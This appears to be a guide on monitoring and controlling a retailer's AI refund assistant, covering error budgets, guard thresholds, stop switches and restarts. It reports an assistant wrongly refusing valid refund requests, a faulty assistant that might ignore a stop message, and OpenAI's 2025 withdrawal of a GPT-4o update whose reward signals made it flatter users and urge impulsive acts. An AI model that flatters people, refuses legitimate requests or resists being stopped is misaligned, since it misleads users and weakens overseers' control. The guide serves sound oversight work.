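Staff read one reply in 20, so three errors in the sample suggest about 60 in the week. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on service-level objectives (targets for reliability), uses the term "burn rate" for how fast a service uses up its error budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly to the end of the period. The retailer has used 60% of its budget in 7 of 30 days, a burn rate of 2.6. At this pace, the budget will run out on day 12 and the month will end with about 257 errors.

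Repairing the fault won't be enough to keep the retailer within its monthly limit. Only 40 more errors are allowed in the remaining 23 days, and the assistant would make about 77 even at its usual rate. The retailer needs extra checks until the end of the month, or its managers have to accept that it will exceed the limit.

Three errors could also be bad luck, since staff would find at least three in about 11% of normal weeks. The true number of errors this week could be anywhere from about 12 to 175. Because all three are the same kind of error, staff can search for the rest. About 20% of customers write after day 30, and 40% of replies state refund terms. If the two are unrelated, software can narrow the week's 23,000 replies to about 1,900, which staff can read in 31 hours for about $930. Suppose they confirm the estimate of 60.

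Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks halts all changes except urgent and security fixes. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must also write a review that includes at least one top-priority repair. The retailer hasn't exceeded its budget yet, but the policy would require it to write a review. The four-week window is better than a calendar month, because with calendar months a team could make 60 errors in the last week of March and 60 in the first week of April without exceeding a monthly limit of 100.

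*The CASE Framework* (2026) links an AI agent's autonomy to its remaining budget, so the agent does less on its own and people review more of its work as the budget shrinks. Once half the budget is gone, the retailer could have staff approve replies about late returns. Lowering the limit on automatic refunds from $100 to $50 would do little, because the errors are in what the assistant writes.

A plain count also treats every error alike. *Evaluation Blindness* counts a critical failure as three errors and a minor one as half an error, which would let the retailer give more weight to a false promise about a sofa than to one about a toaster. The calculation needs testing before it triggers any action, because in the paper's worked example two serious failures in 100,000 credit decisions use up 50% of the budget, but the paper's formula gives 5%.

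### Matching the response to the fault

The Association of Banks in Singapore recommends contingency plans that take effect when a key measure deviates from its expected level, such as switching to a manual process, a backup model or an older version. The retailer's possible responses range from correcting one reply to suspending the assistant, and it may owe customers a correction or money at any stage.

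| Response | Hallucination | Bias | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one reply | Enough for an isolated error | Helps one customer but leaves the pattern | Leaves the cause in place |
| Tighten a threshold | Catches more errors, with more false alarms | Can widen the gap between groups | Gains time while staff look for the cause |
| Send a topic to people | Works if the errors concern one topic | Works only if staff treat the groups more equally | Works if customers have started asking something new |
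| Return to an earlier model or instructions | Works if the new version invents more | Works only if the earlier version passed the same bias test | Works if the new version caused the change |
| Suspend the system | Needed if serious errors continue and nobody can contain them | Needed if it keeps refusing one group what it is owed | Needed if nobody can find a version that works |
| Contact and compensate | Customers who got the false statement | Everyone affected, including those who never complained | Customers served since the change began |

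The best first step for the late refund promises is to restore the old instructions, which takes minutes. *The CASE Framework* treats instructions and policies as numbered releases so that earlier versions can be restored. If the errors had come from a rise in late requests after Christmas, the old instructions would have produced them too.

Tightening the guard model's threshold can cause more trouble, although it looks like a smaller step. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 90% to 95% and doubles the false alarm rate to 4%. Flagged replies would rise from 96 to 164 a day, but the retailer's one reviewer can handle only 120, so the backlog would grow by 44 a day.

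Staff should then write to the 60 customers and honour the promises. Some may already have posted the goods back, so waiting for complaints would make the correction more expensive and less fair.

### Why blocking replies doesn't cure bias

Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 5% of valid refund requests in standard English and 7% of those in a dialect. A guard model that catches 90% of wrongful refusals in both groups cuts these rates to 0.5% and 0.7%, but customers who write in dialect are still 40% more likely to be wrongly refused. If the guard catches only 80% of the wrongful refusals in dialect, that group's rate falls to 1.4%, nearly three times the rate for standard English. The guard then reduces wrongful refusals for both groups but widens the relative gap between them.

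The guard also cannot block some bias, because each reply may follow the rules on its own. If the assistant asks only some customers for a missing delivery date, the retailer can use ordinary code to ask every customer who leaves it out. The retailer should then repeat the paired test and reopen the earlier refusals. AWS's *Enterprise-grade security and governance for generative AI applications* advises organisations to have intervention and escalation procedures ready for when they detect bias in a live system.

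### Warning and stop levels

Crossing a warning level prompts a person to investigate, while crossing a stop level changes the system's behaviour. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* uses both to decide whether to release new versions of a marketing assistant. A version must cite sources in at least 80% of the tests that require them. The software rejects a version that scores below 56%, and engineers examine any version that falls between the two levels. The same approach covers four other measures, including safety and speed. In 38 test runs, the software rejected two versions, and it would have released both if it hadn't measured whether they cited sources.

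A live system needs to react at different speeds. Google suggests alerting someone immediately if a service uses 2% of its monthly error budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, and creating a task for the next working day if it uses 10% in three days. These levels suit services that can count every failure as it happens. The retailer can't do this because its staff read only about seven replies an hour. A single error in a day's sample of 167 gives a burn rate of 6, which happens on about 15% of normal days.

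The retailer therefore needs a minimum sample, say 1,000 replies, before an error rate can trigger corrective action. A single error should be enough if it is serious, such as telling a customer that a dangerous kettle is safe. The retailer can also send the assistant test questions every hour. Google suggests this for services with few users, but warns that successful test requests can hide a fault that affects only real users.

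Software should stop the system automatically when the expected cost of waiting for a person is higher than that of a false alarm. Suppose the assistant usually makes two refunds an hour at night, then makes 30 in one hour. The employee on call needs an hour to respond, and in that time a fault could cause the assistant to pay out the $4,000 left under the daily cap. A false stop would leave 20 customers waiting until morning, at a cost of $5 each. An automatic stop is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 100/(4,000 + 100), or 2.4%. Staff can review a worrying result from a paired test before deciding what to do, because it takes only about an hour to read the 30 pairs that differ.

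### Restarting

If the same threshold triggers both suspension and restart, the system can switch on and off repeatedly. A suspended assistant also makes no errors, so its error rate falls to zero, which would trigger a restart before the fault is fixed. Restarting must therefore require evidence that the repair works.

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes a common design for software that depends on an unreliable service. After too many failures, the "breaker" opens and blocks all requests to the service. When a timer runs out, the breaker lets a few through as a trial. If they all succeed, normal service resumes, and if any fails, the breaker opens again.

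The retailer can copy the trial with two changes. The trial should start after someone has edited the faulty instructions, rather than on a timer, which makes sense for an overloaded server because it may recover without help. The trial also has to be much larger. If a fault affects 1 reply in 100, a trial of 20 replies has an 82% chance of missing it, and the retailer needs about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Staff should approve the trial replies before customers get them.

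### Who may stop the system

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person must always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. In *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, Constantin (2026) reports his argument that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular code but can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or internal numbers. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He concludes that companies should treat a model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, with limited privileges, a log of its actions and controls outside the model.

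Microsoft sells guardrails, so Nadella has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is still sound because it doesn't depend on models being malicious. Constantin also reports Nadella's view that a company remains responsible whatever assurances its provider gives, so the retailer can't leave the brake to its supplier.

At the retailer, the supervisor on duty should be able to stop the assistant without asking anyone. If stopping it requires a director's approval, it may run all weekend before staff can reach the director. Restarting can wait until two people approve it, one who knows the refund rules and one who made the repair. Under Thurgood's policy, disagreements about the budget go to the chief technology officer, which is sensible as long as the system stays stopped until they are resolved.

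The supervisor's switch should cancel the assistant's permission to use the payment software, because a faulty assistant might not act on a message telling it to stop. The switch may also interrupt a task. If the assistant has paid a refund but not yet recorded it on the order, an employee who takes over the case might pay the refund again. The software should therefore list all unfinished tasks when someone uses the switch.

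The retailer can test this authority with an unannounced drill. A manager reports a fictitious fault on a Sunday evening, and the supervisor has to stop a copy of the assistant that is making test payments. The manager records the time from the report to the last payment. The drill may reveal that the supervisor's password has expired, or that they phoned someone for permission first.

### Rehearsing the fallback

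It would be unrealistic for the retailer's staff to take over all of the assistant's work. The assistant sends about 3,300 replies a day. At four minutes each, these would take 222 hours, which would require 37 employees working six hours each. Even the 1,300 daily replies that state refund terms would require 15 employees. A realistic fallback is a page with the published refund terms and a request form, with staff reserved for dangerous products and urgent deadlines.

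Microsoft suggests recording requests during a stop and running them again once the service is back. For refunds, the software must first remove any that staff have already paid and should assess the rest by the date of the original request.

A backup model needs rehearsal as well. The retailer should run its golden set on the backup every month and give the backup's guard its own threshold. It should also switch refund questions to the form for an hour on a quiet day, which might reveal that the requests go to an inbox nobody reads, or that staff can see orders only through the assistant's screen. AWS recommends being able to restore a degraded system within a time the business can accept, and the retailer can tell whether it meets its own target only by rehearsing.

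### How OpenAI withdrew an over-flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, which score the model's answers so that training can make high-scoring ones more likely. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI published this early assessment within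 days of withdrawing the update.

The model did well in OpenAI's own evaluations before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were thinking more of its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy explicitly. None of the release tests measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI had a written rule against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has an entire section on the subject. OpenAI considered the testers' concerns but gave more weight to the positive results and launched the model.

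The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. A company that rents its model could need longer, since it may have to wait for the provider.

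OpenAI then changed its release rules. Behavioural problems, such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or based on testers' judgement. The company also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

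The retailer's friendlier instructions could have passed the same kind of trial, because customers will probably rate a promised refund higher than a correct refusal. A tester's unease should therefore be enough to hold a release. To keep one nervous tester from blocking every release, the retailer can set a deadline of a few days for turning the concern into a test. For example, "It seems too eager to please" could lead to a test that runs 200 refund requests made after day 30 on both the old and the new instructions.

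### Learning from an incident without learning the mistakes

Organisations should add cases from each incident to the golden set. For the late promises, the retailer can add several of the 60 conversations, plus versions of them dated day 29, when the promise would have been right. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, new tests came from rejected versions and real use, and the collection grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. The success rate fell as the tests became harder, so the retailer should report results on old and new cases separately.

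The review may also show that a rule was unclear. If R1 didn't say whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" counts as a promise, staff should add the phrase as an example before anyone retrains the guard model. Thurgood's policy states that it isn't meant as a punishment. The retailer's reviews need the same principle because they depend on staff reporting errors that software doesn't detect. Of 36 public incidents in *Evaluation Blindness*, 19 raised no alert and were found only through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The share may differ for everyday errors, since public incidents are mostly severe.

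Retraining the guard on reviewers' decisions can teach it their mistakes. If reviewers catch 70% of the flagged violations, 12% of the replies they approve still break a rule, and the training data would label these as acceptable. These are probably the violations that look most like good replies. The guard would learn to pass them, so reviewers would no longer see them and the queue would appear to improve.

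OpenAI's thumbs-up signal is a related warning, although it came from users rather than trained reviewers. The retailer should have an experienced employee relabel the approved replies without seeing the first verdict. It should also add the errors the guard missed, which never appear in the review queue, and keep the golden set out of the training data. The Association of Banks in Singapore recommends comparing a retrained model with the older version before accepting it.

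### Reporting an incident

Nadella's proposed principles include quickly telling the people affected when a system fails or is compromised. The legal duties are narrower. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, a company using a high-risk system will have to inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident. Like the Act's rules on human oversight, this duty doesn't apply yet, and it probably won't cover a refund assistant.

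Other laws can apply whether or not AI was involved. If the assistant shows one customer another's address, data-protection law may require the retailer to notify the regulator and sometimes the customer whose address was shown. The retailer may also have to report a dangerous kettle to a product-safety authority. Some of these duties have short deadlines, so the retailer should decide before launch who will report incidents and keep that person's phone number with the instructions for stopping the assistant.
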